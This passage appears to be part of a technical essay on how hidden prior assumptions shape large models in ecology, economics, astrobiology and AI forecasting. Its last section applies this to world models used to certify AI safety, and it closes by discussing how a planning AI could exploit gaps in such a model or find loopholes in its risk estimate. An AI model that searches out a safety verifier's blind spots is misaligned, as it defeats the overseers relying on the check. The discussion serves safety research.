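Measuring distance in this way can also show that a flat prior is far from neutral. Simpson and colleagues criticise the use of a uniform prior for the degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. With an upper limit of 1,000, about 97% of the prior probability is on values above 30, where the t distribution is almost normal. Raising the limit to be more cautious leaves even less prior probability for heavy tails.

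The epidemiologist's prior on σ stays equally vague however many regions she adds, because all the regions share the same σ. The model still assumes that their effects are normally distributed. The original problem returns if she uses many separate components with independent priors. With 50 components and the same settings for each prior, the total variance they contribute is 4.7, give or take 1.5. Two people one standard deviation above and below the average would then differ in risk by a factor of nearly 80, even though she thought each component was probably small.

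Simpson and colleagues warn that independent priors on separate components may not prevent overfitting. They exclude models in which the number of flexibility parameters keeps growing, except for sparse regression, for which they modify their approach. They also discuss joint priors across components. The R2D2 prior addresses the same problem in regression.

### Asking experts about outcomes

Experts can also supply the prior itself. Hagar and Stevens (2023), in *Posterior Ramifications of Prior Dependence Structures*, trace the idea of asking experts about observable outcomes back to at least 1980, when Joseph Kadane and colleagues derived priors for regression coefficients from experts' predictions. For instance, an expert gives a median and a plausible range for the outcome of a new case, and the analyst searches for hyperparameters that make simulated outcomes match them.

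A few answers from an expert can't determine a joint prior over many unknowns, so the analyst's choice of prior family determines the rest. An actuary might say that about 15 in 1,000 people aged 64 will die within the year, and almost certainly between 5 and 45. The analyst can reweight the death-rate prior to match this exactly. But the prior will still put about 95% probability on the death rate at 50 being between 12% and 29% of the rate at 64, which the analyst never asked about.

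Dependence between unknowns is especially easy to leave out. Hagar and Stevens list several recent methods that cover only one unknown or assume that the unknowns are independent. In other methods, experts say how they would revise their opinion of one unknown after learning another, but 1,000 species form 499,500 pairs. Asking about the average occupancy across all species can be more efficient. If the ecologist gives 0.25 to 0.75 as a 95% range for that average, a common correlation of about 0.19 between species reproduces her answer. This works only if she is willing to treat all pairs of species alike.

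Hagar and Stevens question whether specifying elaborate dependence in a prior is worth the effort, because many kinds of prior dependence can't persist in the posterior when samples are large. Their result assumes a fixed number of unknowns and a growing amount of data, so it doesn't apply to someone like the pharmacologist's colleague, who had only one measurement of each compound.

Experts also get tired and misunderstand questions. A 2010 review that Hagar and Stevens cite found that researchers had rarely evaluated whether elicitation methods were feasible. More recent methods let experts see the consequences of their answers immediately and revise the answers. This makes the checking procedure part of the elicitation, though again only for the consequences shown.

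An analyst could use a language model to answer all 499,500 questions about pairs of species with little effort. But if she asks it for a separate range for each unknown and assumes independence, she gets the same concentration as before, with better-informed marginals. Answers about pairs may also fail to form a valid table of correlations, as happened with most of the tables in the democracy example. Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this, because the answers can all share the same error. The model may also have been trained on the analyst's data, in which case using its answers as a prior counts those data twice. She can test for overconfidence by asking for ranges for totals and averages that became known only after the model's training ended, then counting how often the true values fall inside.

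## What have large models in science, economics and forecasting turned out to assume?

Researchers often look for hidden beliefs only after a model's answers seem wrong. This happened in the 1990s with BALEEN II, a model that tracks the bowhead whale population of the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas by age. Commercial whalers had severely depleted the population after 1848, and the International Whaling Commission limits how many whales communities in Alaska and Chukotka may take. Its Scientific Committee used the model to advise on these limits.

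In 1994 the committee gave a separate prior to each of seven biological quantities, including the age at which females mature and the yearly survival rates of adults and juveniles. But any six of these quantities determine the seventh, so the seventh had two priors, one from experts and one implied by the other six. The model also linked the population before 1848 to the population in 1993, and each had its own prior.

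The committee's original method conditioned on the two priors agreeing. Brandon, Breiwick and colleagues (2007) explain in *Constructing a coherent joint prior while respecting biological realism* that this made the answer depend on how analysts wrote the model, a problem called the Borel paradox. Also, when analysts projected the population forward from 1848, the estimated rate of recent growth differed substantially from the rate in the whale counts, even though those counts were the main data.

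### Bayesian melding

The statisticians David Poole and Adrian Raftery proposed a remedy, which they published in full in 2000. Bayesian melding accepts that an output has two priors and combines them. Let τ = f(θ) be the output that the model computes from its inputs θ, p*(τ) the prior that the inputs induce, and p(τ) the prior that experts state directly. The pooled prior, as given in *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015), is

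p̃(τ) ∝ p*(τ)^α × p(τ)^(1−α),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The analyst then multiplies the original prior on the inputs by p̃(τ)/p*(τ), so that the inputs and the output agree. If α is 0, this is the same replacement that Kessler and colleagues use. If α is 1, the experts' view of the output has no effect.

Suppose the inputs imply that the whales increase by 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while experts who think about growth directly say 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both priors are normal and have equal weight, the pooled prior has a mean of 2.4%. If the prior induced by the inputs had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the pooled mean would be 2.02%. The narrower prior has more influence on the pooled mean, so an induced prior that is narrow only because of concentration will largely determine the result unless its weight, α, is close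 to 0.

The committee dropped the prior on juvenile survival in 1997. Critics of melding objected that its result for population size depended on the choice of α. They preferred to keep only the prior on recent numbers and calculate backwards to 1848, an approach that gave smaller errors in simulations. The 1998 assessment used both approaches.

### Combinations that the model rejects

Removing the duplicate priors left another hidden belief. *Why do Bayesian and maximum likelihood assessments … of bowhead whales differ?* (Punt and Butterworth, 2000) compared the Bayesian analysis with one that used only the priors' upper and lower limits and ignored their shapes. In the second analysis, the whales appeared more productive and less depleted.

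The key input was the maximum sustainable yield rate, the share of the population that hunters could take every year when the population is at its most productive size. The committee gave it a uniform prior with mean 3.5%, intending to treat all values in the range alike. The other inputs had independent priors, and the model rejected any combination that was biologically impossible, such as one in which juveniles would have to survive better than adults. The prior that remained for a yield rate r was therefore

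effective prior of r ∝ stated prior of r × probability that the model accepts the other inputs, given r.

Because low rates are compatible with almost any values of the other inputs and high rates with only some, the rejections cut the mean from 3.5% to 2.09% before the analysis used any data. The effective prior for the population's recent growth had a median of 1.68% a year, whereas the estimate from the counts alone was 3.5%, with a 90% interval from 1.4% to 5.6%.

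Punt and Butterworth found the cause by elimination. Making the two most informative input priors uniform hardly changed the results, so their shapes were not the main reason. They then tried a model with only two inputs, which never rejects a combination. With this model, one measure used in setting catches was 216 in the Bayesian analysis and 233 in the other analysis. Under BALEEN II, the figures were 215 and 267. The two models didn't use exactly the same data, but the much smaller gap supports the explanation that rejecting combinations caused the difference.

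Independent priors cause the problem because they generate so many biologically impossible combinations of parameters. Rejecting those combinations is reasonable. In real populations, late maturity tends to go with high survival, so a joint prior based on well-studied populations would include that correlation and leave the model nothing to reject, but nobody had such data for bowheads. Punt and Butterworth also point out that the committee could have given juvenile survival a uniform prior and used the limits on the interval between calves to reject combinations. That choice would have been just as defensible but would have produced a different effective prior.

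Later counts fit the faster growth better. Brandon and colleagues list estimates of 4,765 whales in 1978 and 10,545 in 2001, or growth of about 3.5% a year, though the early estimate was imprecise. They also tested different rules for redrawing the inputs after a rejection. The choice of rule mattered most for a walrus population off East Greenland, where the only data available to correct the prior was a single rough estimate of 1,000 animals.

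### Shocks to the economy

Economists use vector autoregressions to study how an economy responds to unexpected events, such as a surprise rise in interest rates. The model predicts each of n variables from the past values of all of them. The prediction errors have a covariance matrix Σ, which the data can reveal. But economists want to trace the errors to n separate causes, or shocks, and for that they need a matrix A that satisfies

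A Aᵀ = Σ.

If P is one such matrix, then so is PQ for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Every choice of Q fits the data equally well. A common method draws Q from a uniform distribution over all orthogonal matrices and keeps the draws in which the responses have the expected signs, such as a rise in interest rates lowering inflation.

In 2015, Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton derived the distribution that this uniform prior implies for individual responses. Let h be the immediate effect of one shock on one variable, divided by the standard deviation of that variable's prediction error. Before any sign restrictions, h is distributed like one coordinate of a random direction in n dimensions, so its density is proportional to (1 − h²)^((n−3)/2). The square of h is the share of the variable's error variance that the shock explains.

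| Variables | Density of h is highest | Average share explained by one shock | 95% of the prior is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | near −1 and 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | nowhere (flat) | 33% | 90% |
| 6 | at 0 | 17% | 57% |
| 20 | at 0 | 5% | 19% |

An economist who adds variables to be thorough thus becomes more confident that any one shock has little immediate effect on any one variable. The cause is again the near-orthogonality of random directions, but here the data can never correct the belief. Unlimited data would determine Σ exactly, but the posterior for Q would still be the uniform prior restricted to the rotations with the right signs. Baumeister and Hamilton (2017) say people commonly think that these methods nevertheless impose no meaningful beliefs beyond the signs. They recommend stating priors directly on economic quantities, such as how strongly demand reacts to price.

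Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian defend the usual method in *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*. They derive the prior for the whole set of responses and find no evidence that it is unintentionally informative in typical applications. They consider the concerns greatly overstated, and add that Baumeister and Hamilton's alternative has the same weakness, because priors on economic quantities can imply highly implausible responses.

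Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) prove in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* that a uniform prior on rotations is exactly what an analyst needs for a uniform joint prior over all the sets of responses that fit the data equally well. This is compatible with Baumeister and Hamilton's 2015 result, which concerns single responses, because a joint distribution can be uniform even when its individual coordinates are not. For example, a uniform distribution over the surface of a sphere has uniform coordinates only in three dimensions. Arias and colleagues defend the prior for conclusions about all the responses together.

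In 2018, Baumeister and Hamilton raised a further objection, which called the results of nearly a hundred prominent studies into question. They found that the uniform prior can make a positive answer to a typical economic question more likely than a negative one. In the latest reply, *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (July 2026), Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner attribute this asymmetry to an unacknowledged sign restriction. Without that restriction, they argue, the prior for each response is symmetric given Σ and the model's other estimated coefficients.

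Suppose a model has two variables, prices and output, and their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the data. Under the uniform prior, a randomly chosen shock is equally likely to raise or lower output. But if the economist considers only shocks that raise prices, the prior and the correlation together imply a two-thirds probability that such a shock also raises output.

The reply explains where the asymmetry comes from, but an economist who asks about a shock that raises prices can't avoid the restriction, and more data would not change her answer of two thirds. The prior hardly matters when the sign restrictions allow only a narrow range of responses. When the range is wide, a reported average or most likely response depends heavily on the prior, so it would be safer to report the whole range.

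### What the starting point explains

Flat priors on a vector autoregression's coefficients contain a different belief, about the long run. Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri addressed it in *Priors for the Long Run* (2019), building on earlier work by Christopher Sims. A single variable is enough to show the problem. Suppose its value each quarter is

yₜ = c + 0.98yₜ₋₁ + shock,

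where the shocks have standard deviation 1 and the series starts at zero. An analyst gives c a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which looks modest because c is then about as large as a typical shock. But the series drifts towards a long-run level of c/(1 − 0.98), or 50c. After ten years the predictable part of the movement has a prior standard deviation of 28, while all the shocks together contribute only 4.5. The analyst has assumed that about 97% of the variance after ten years was already settled by c and the starting value. A wider prior on c would raise that share.

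A long series would correct this, but economists often have only a few decades of data and many coefficients to estimate. In the fitted model, slow historical changes can then appear as a predictable path from the starting values, and long-range forecasts extend that path. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri replace the flat prior with one based on economic theory, which suggests, for example, that consumption and output tend to grow together, so their ratio should not drift far. They found that this improved forecasts, particularly over long horizons.

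### Civilisations in the galaxy

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets for each of those stars, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People who use a single best guess for each factor often conclude that the galaxy should contain many civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that conclusion and the lack of any sign of other civilisations.

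In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the paradox comes from using single guesses, which amounts to claiming complete certainty about every factor. Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor instead has an independent uniform prior between 0 and 0.2, the mean number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

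"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses priors that are uniform on a logarithmic scale for most factors in the Drake equation. The prior for L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, runs from 100 years to 10 billion years. The rate at which life arises has a log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Together, the priors give a mean of about 27 million for N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but also a 52% chance that N is below one and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. After accounting for the failure to detect anyone, the paper puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how informative that failure is.

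Assuming the factors are independent affects these numbers less than one might expect. If the nine factors in the toy example are always equal, the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 21% to 28%, because low values then occur together. Another obvious objection is that very wide priors drive the numbers.

The width of the prior on the origin of life matters much more. The table keeps their other priors and changes only this one.

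| Prior on the rate at which life arises | Chance that N is below one | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude | 52% | 38% |
| Standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude | 41% | under 10% |
| Life always arises on habitable planets | 10% | practically zero |

Under a very wide log-normal prior, life arises on nearly every habitable planet in about half the draws, and in most of the rest it is so rare that the galaxy is empty, with few draws in between. A wide prior on the log-odds likewise put most of its probability near 0 and 1. Widening the log-normal prior further would move the 52% only to about 55%. The figure is near one half mainly because the prior is centred on about one origin of life per habitable planet. Shifting that centre by 20 orders of magnitude changes the figure to about 38% or 66%, depending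 on the direction.

The objection therefore undermines the specific percentages more than the main argument. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord needed to show only that an empty galaxy was plausible before anyone looked, and even the 10% in the last row is enough for that. They also built distributions from other researchers' published estimates and reached a similar conclusion. Restoring the paradox would require good evidence that several of the factors, including the origin of life, are not very small. But the 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe comes almost entirely from one very wide prior, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement.

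### A forecast of AI progress

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of AI, published in April 2025 along with simulations of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. One simulation extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the systems can complete. This horizon doubled at a steady pace in some of the simulated futures, but in a large share of the others it grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

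The online writer titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued at length that this faster curve was poorly justified. Its mathematics also makes the forecast insensitive to how good AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total cannot exceed 10T. With T = 5 months, the horizon reaches any length, even a million years, within 50 months. Suppose a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of 1,000 hours.

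| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40 months | 28 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 139 months | 47 months |

Starting with an AI about a million times less capable delays the result by more than eight years under steady doubling, but by only 19 months under the faster curve. Critics ran a similar comparison on the actual simulation, and one of its authors conceded that the result was probably wrong. He said the settings were suited to the current horizon, and that he would have assumed a much lower chance of such aggressive growth if AI had started from a lower one. He also called the implementation crude and said growth should ideally have some chance of speeding up after each doubling, rather than only from the start.

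But he defended the basic idea that growth could become faster than exponential. One reason is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. Another is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on its horizon, and steady doubling never produces an unlimited horizon. These reasons justify giving the faster curve some weight, but they don't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

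*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also addresses titotal's broader complaint that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual or empirical support. The forecasters consider a flawed but explicit model worth publishing because others can see the reasoning and improve on it, as happened here. They had already updated the model in June 2025, before the critique appeared, and titotal thought the update met some of the objections but not most. They have since replaced the model, so the critique doesn't apply directly to their current forecasts. A weakness in the curve also doesn't show that the forecast dates were too early, since a poorly supported assumption can still be roughly right.

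### Different causes of the same surprise

In all these cases, people chose inputs one at a time, and the model's structure produced a belief about the output that they had not chosen. Only the prior on rotations is a clear example of concentration, and only when there are many variables. The belief came from rejected combinations of inputs in the whale model, from dividing by a small number in the long-run forecasts, and from a sum with a finite limit in the AI forecast. In the Drake calculation, the prior on N spreads over dozens of orders of magnitude, which is almost the opposite of concentration.

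A modeller who looks only for narrow averages would therefore miss most of these problems. It also helps to change an input that ought to matter and see whether the answer moves. When Punt and Butterworth changed the shapes of their priors, it had little effect, so they learned that the shapes weren't responsible. A millionfold change in the starting horizon made so little difference to the AI forecast that its critics learned how much depended on the growth curve. In the Drake calculation the answer does move, and the test shows that one input accounts for most of it.

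The cases also differ in whether more data would help. When Punt and Butterworth halved the assumed errors in the whale counts, the Bayesian results moved towards those of the other analysis. A long enough economic series would correct the belief about starting values, but no amount of data on the same economic variables would change the prior on rotations. An economist can narrow that uncertainty only with information from outside the model, such as separate evidence on how strongly buyers respond to prices.

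## What could a world model used to certify an AI system be assuming?

The whale model advised people, who could revise a catch limit after the next count. Some researchers want to use large models to prove in advance that an AI system is safe to run. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals with three parts:

- A world model, which is a generative model of the AI system's environment that predicts the consequences of its actions.
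- A safety specification, which defines mathematically which consequences are acceptable.
- A verifier, which is a procedure for proving that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or for bounding the chance that it doesn't.

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model might describe generators, lines, weather and demand, and the specification might limit the yearly chance of a large blackout to one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify such a figure, because testers can always miss a serious failure. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

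The verifier's bound applies to the world model, not directly to the world. If M is the world model and θ stands for all its unknowns, the bound concerns

P_M(harm) = the average of P(harm | θ) over M's joint distribution for θ.

This distribution is the joint prior, or the posterior once the model has been updated on data. Even a flawless proof that P_M(harm) is below one in a million therefore depends on the assumptions in M about how the unknowns are related.

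### Where the proposal stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal since mid-2024. The programme has £59 million, and its first director, David Dalrymple, is now a technical adviser (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan included training specialised AI systems to work with the programme's modelling and proof tools, but ARIA cancelled that part. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The new director, Ammann, adds in the revised plan (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees had become less likely.

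The programme now focuses on open-source tools for modelling and proof, and on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. It dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, but ARIA still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among possible areas for demonstrating the tools. Proofs about software often need only a small world model. For translating a program from one programming language to another, the world model Dalrymple and colleagues describe covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Hidden priors therefore probably matter little for the programme's current projects and more for a power grid.

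For complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, a program that makes random draws and so defines a probability distribution. AI would write most of it, and people could read it.

Researchers have built small systems along these lines. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) learns video games by keeping a probability distribution over programs that describe the possible rules, which it updates using its own play and verbal advice. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write a new probabilistic program for each situation, as a model of how people reason. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes earlier systems that turn a verbal description into a program, sample scenes from it and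 run them through a physics simulator. These games and short scenes are far simpler than a power grid, and none of this work involves certification.

### Why modular programs tend towards independence

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds world models for two Atari games from hundreds of small programs written by a language model. Each program covers one rule, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. To keep the calculations manageable, the combined model treats the features of each object on the next screen as independent, given everything that has happened so far. *PoE-World* also avoids hidden variables shared by all the programs, because adding one would mean revising every program.

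The method worked well, and it was the only one in the comparison that scored any points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The independence assumption is milder than it sounds, because every program receives the same history. The model fits its weights to data without a prior, so this is not a case of prior concentration, but it shows why someone who builds a model from parts would leave out links between them.

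In a probabilistic program, separate random draws are independent unless the programmer connects them. If different people or AI systems write the parts, each can add unknowns to their own part, but someone has to consider several parts together to link the unknowns in them. Large modular world models will therefore probably contain too much independence. This is an inference, as none of these projects measured how often language models leave out links that matter.

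### A thousand components

Suppose an AI system controls 1,000 components, and harm occurs if 30 or more fail in the same year. An engineer knows little about their reliability, so she gives each component's yearly failure chance a flat prior between 0 and 0.02. Her program could draw a separate failure chance for each component, or draw one chance and use it for all of them. The two versions may differ only in whether one line of code is inside or outside a loop, and each component's own prior is the same in both.

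With separate chances, component i fails with probability E(pᵢ) = 0.01, averaged over its prior. The components are independent, so the number of failures N has a binomial distribution:

P(N ≥ 30) = sum over k from 30 to 1,000 of C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000−k) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Only the mean of the prior appears in this formula. N would have the same distribution if the engineer were certain that every failure chance was 1%, or if she thought each was equally likely to be 0 or 2%. As with the ecologist's 1,000 species, her vagueness about the components averages out, leaving 95% prior probability on an average failure chance between 0.96% and 1.04%.

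With one shared chance p, the calculation averages over p last:

P(N ≥ 30) = (1/0.02) × ∫ P(N ≥ 30 | p) dp, for p from 0 to 0.02, = 1.5 × 10⁻³.

The second model's probability is about 7,000 times the first's. When p is near 2%, about 20 failures are normal and 30 are not very surprising. If the specification allows a yearly chance of one in a million, a verifier could correctly prove that the first model meets the limit and that the second exceeds it by a factor of 1,500. An auditor who reviewed the components one at a time would find no difference between the models.

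The arithmetic doesn't show which model is right. Giving each component a separate chance of failure would be reasonable for unrelated components whose average failure rate is well known, but not for 1,000 copies of a new design.

### Evidence that failures go together

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n. If their failures are independent, both components fail with probability at most 1/n². They suggest that similar reasoning could apply to several AI models that screen for malicious inputs. But if the models always miss the same inputs, they can all fail together with probability as high as 1/n.

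Experiments on software suggest that even separately written programs rarely fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

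Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on an average of 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have failed on an average of less than one input.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

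These experiments are strong evidence against assuming that programs doing the same job make independent errors. They are weaker evidence about the parts of a world model, because those parts do different jobs. But if one language model writes all the parts, it could leave the same shared cause out of each.

### Writing in shared causes

The most direct remedy is to add the missing causes to the program, such as a common supplier, a heatwave or a faulty software update. Even a rare shared cause can make many failures in the same year much more likely. Suppose an event that happens about once in 10,000 years disables 50 of the engineer's components at once, chosen at random. Each component's yearly failure chance rises only from 1% to 1.0005%, which no realistic test of single components would detect. But in the model with separate failure chances, the chance of 30 or more failures rises from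 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000.

This remedy works only for causes that somebody thinks of. The engineer can also simulate the total number of failures per year and ask colleagues whether the range is plausible. The model's 95% range is 4 to 17 failures with separate chances and 0 to 23 with one shared chance. Someone with no opinion about one-in-a-million events might still object to the narrower range if they have seen whole batches turn out well or badly.

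### Worst cases over a set of models

If the engineer doesn't know how the components are linked, she could use a set of models and require the bound to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which is hard to describe with a single distribution. They also want world models to represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can reasonably express as probabilities. Ammann keeps this aim in the revised plan, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on languages for defining such models.

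The worst case depends heavily on what the set allows.

| Assumption about the 1,000 components | Chance of 30 or more failures in a year |
|---|---|
| A separate unknown failure chance for each | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, plus a shared event once in 10,000 years | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One unknown failure chance for all | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Worst case when every failure chance can be up to 2%, with no shared events | 0.021 |
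| Worst case when every failure chance is 1% and failures can be linked in any way | 0.33 |

The last figure is exact. If 30 randomly chosen components fail together in one year out of three, and none fail in the other years, each component still has a 1% yearly failure chance. If exactly ten fail every year, the chance of 30 failures is zero. So knowing each component's failure chance only narrows the chance of harm to between zero and one third.

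A conservative specification can avoid this difficulty when a single failure is enough for harm. If each of 1,000 parts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most one in 1,000, however the failures are linked. Assuming independence would lower this figure by only about 0.05%. This approach is much more demanding when harm requires many failures together. To prove that the chance of 30 or more failures is at most one in a million, without assuming anything about how they are linked, the engineer would need parts with a yearly failure chance of at most 3 in 100 million, instead of 1%, which could make certification practically impossible.

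### Cautious pooling

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a compromise between averaging over models and taking the worst case over all of them. They compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, so they base the bound on the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

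Their more general method, which doesn't require the observations to be independent, works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is never below the true chance of harm.

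Suppose the engineer gives 99% probability to the model with separate failure chances and 1% to the model with one shared chance. Ordinary averaging puts the chance of harm at 1.5 in 100,000, about 70 times the figure from the first model alone. If α is at most 0.01, cautious pooling keeps the shared model, and the bound becomes 1.5 in 1,000. For the bound to hold with 95% probability if the shared model is true, she needs α below 0.0005.

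The guarantee requires the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. If the components are unrelated in every model in the collection, cautious pooling can't recover a link between those components. Bengio and colleagues note that their results cover a countable list of theories, and they cite Freedman and Diaconis on how much harder it is to characterise consistency for larger collections.

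The result also depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose each component's failure chance is either 0 or 2%, with equal probability. If the engineer treats this whole description as one theory, the chance of harm is again 2 in 10 million. If she instead treats every combination of failure chances as a theory, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, each with a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guarantee then requires an α so small that, before any data arrive, she has to keep every theory, including the one in which all the chances are 2%. The bound rises to 2.1%, although her joint prior hasn't changed.

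Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and a reward that was too large caused an explosion. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With α near one, it allowed frequent explosions. At values in between, the safeguard performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The experiment drew each hidden list from the agent's prior, so it didn't test what happens when the joint prior is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the difficulty of quickly finding the most alarming plausible theory as open problems.

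### Whether later data would correct the model

Another reply is that the model will learn from experience. Suppose the true chance of failing each year is 2% for all 1,000 components, repairs don't change it, and 20 fail every year. The table shows each model's expected number of failures for the following year.

| Data so far | Separate failure chances | One shared chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
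| 1 year, 20 failures | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 10 years, 200 failures | 10.3 | about 19 |

After the first year, the chance of 30 or more failures in the next year is about 6 in 1,000 under the shared model, but still about 2 in 10 million under the model with separate chances. The second estimate hardly changes because, in that model, each failure is evidence about only one component.

Comparing the models would help much sooner. A year with exactly 20 failures is about 12 times as probable under the shared model, so the engineer who gave that model a 1% probability would raise it to 11%. Checking the total would also work, since the total over ten years would be about ten standard deviations above what the model with separate chances predicted. Ammann wants tools that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system is running. Such tools could catch this mistake if they track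 the total as well as the individual components.

A rare shared event may cause harm before there is enough data to correct the model. Even unlimited data wouldn't correct a model that cannot represent such events. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the posterior moves to the theories closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Among models with independent failures, the closest one gives every component the correct failure chance. In the example with a shared event once in 10,000 years, that model would still put the chance of 30 or more failures at about 2 in 10 million, roughly 500 times too low.

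### Which aggregates to check

Nobody can check every aggregate, but certification has an advantage over most uses of a model because the safety specification defines the outcome that matters. The engineer doesn't need a sensible prior for every group if she has a sensible one for 30 or more failures. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are partly right, since anyone can run the program and see what it implies, but an assumption of independence may appear in the code only as the absence of a link.

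The advantage shrinks when the specification is broad. "No serious harm to people" covers a huge number of routes to harm, each with its own combination of unknowns. A low total probability of harm doesn't show which of those combinations the model has wrongly ruled out.

An AI system that plans its actions could make this worse. The theorem by Ritov and colleagues concerned weights that happened to match the prior's errors. A planner that searches through many actions for one with a low predicted chance of harm could produce such a match through the search itself, because it will tend to favour actions whose danger the model underestimates. Bengio and colleagues raise the related concern that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate of risk. Their experiment doesn't establish how strongly a planner would exploit missing links in a large world model, because its agent chose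 among ten fixed actions and didn't search for weaknesses in the safeguard.
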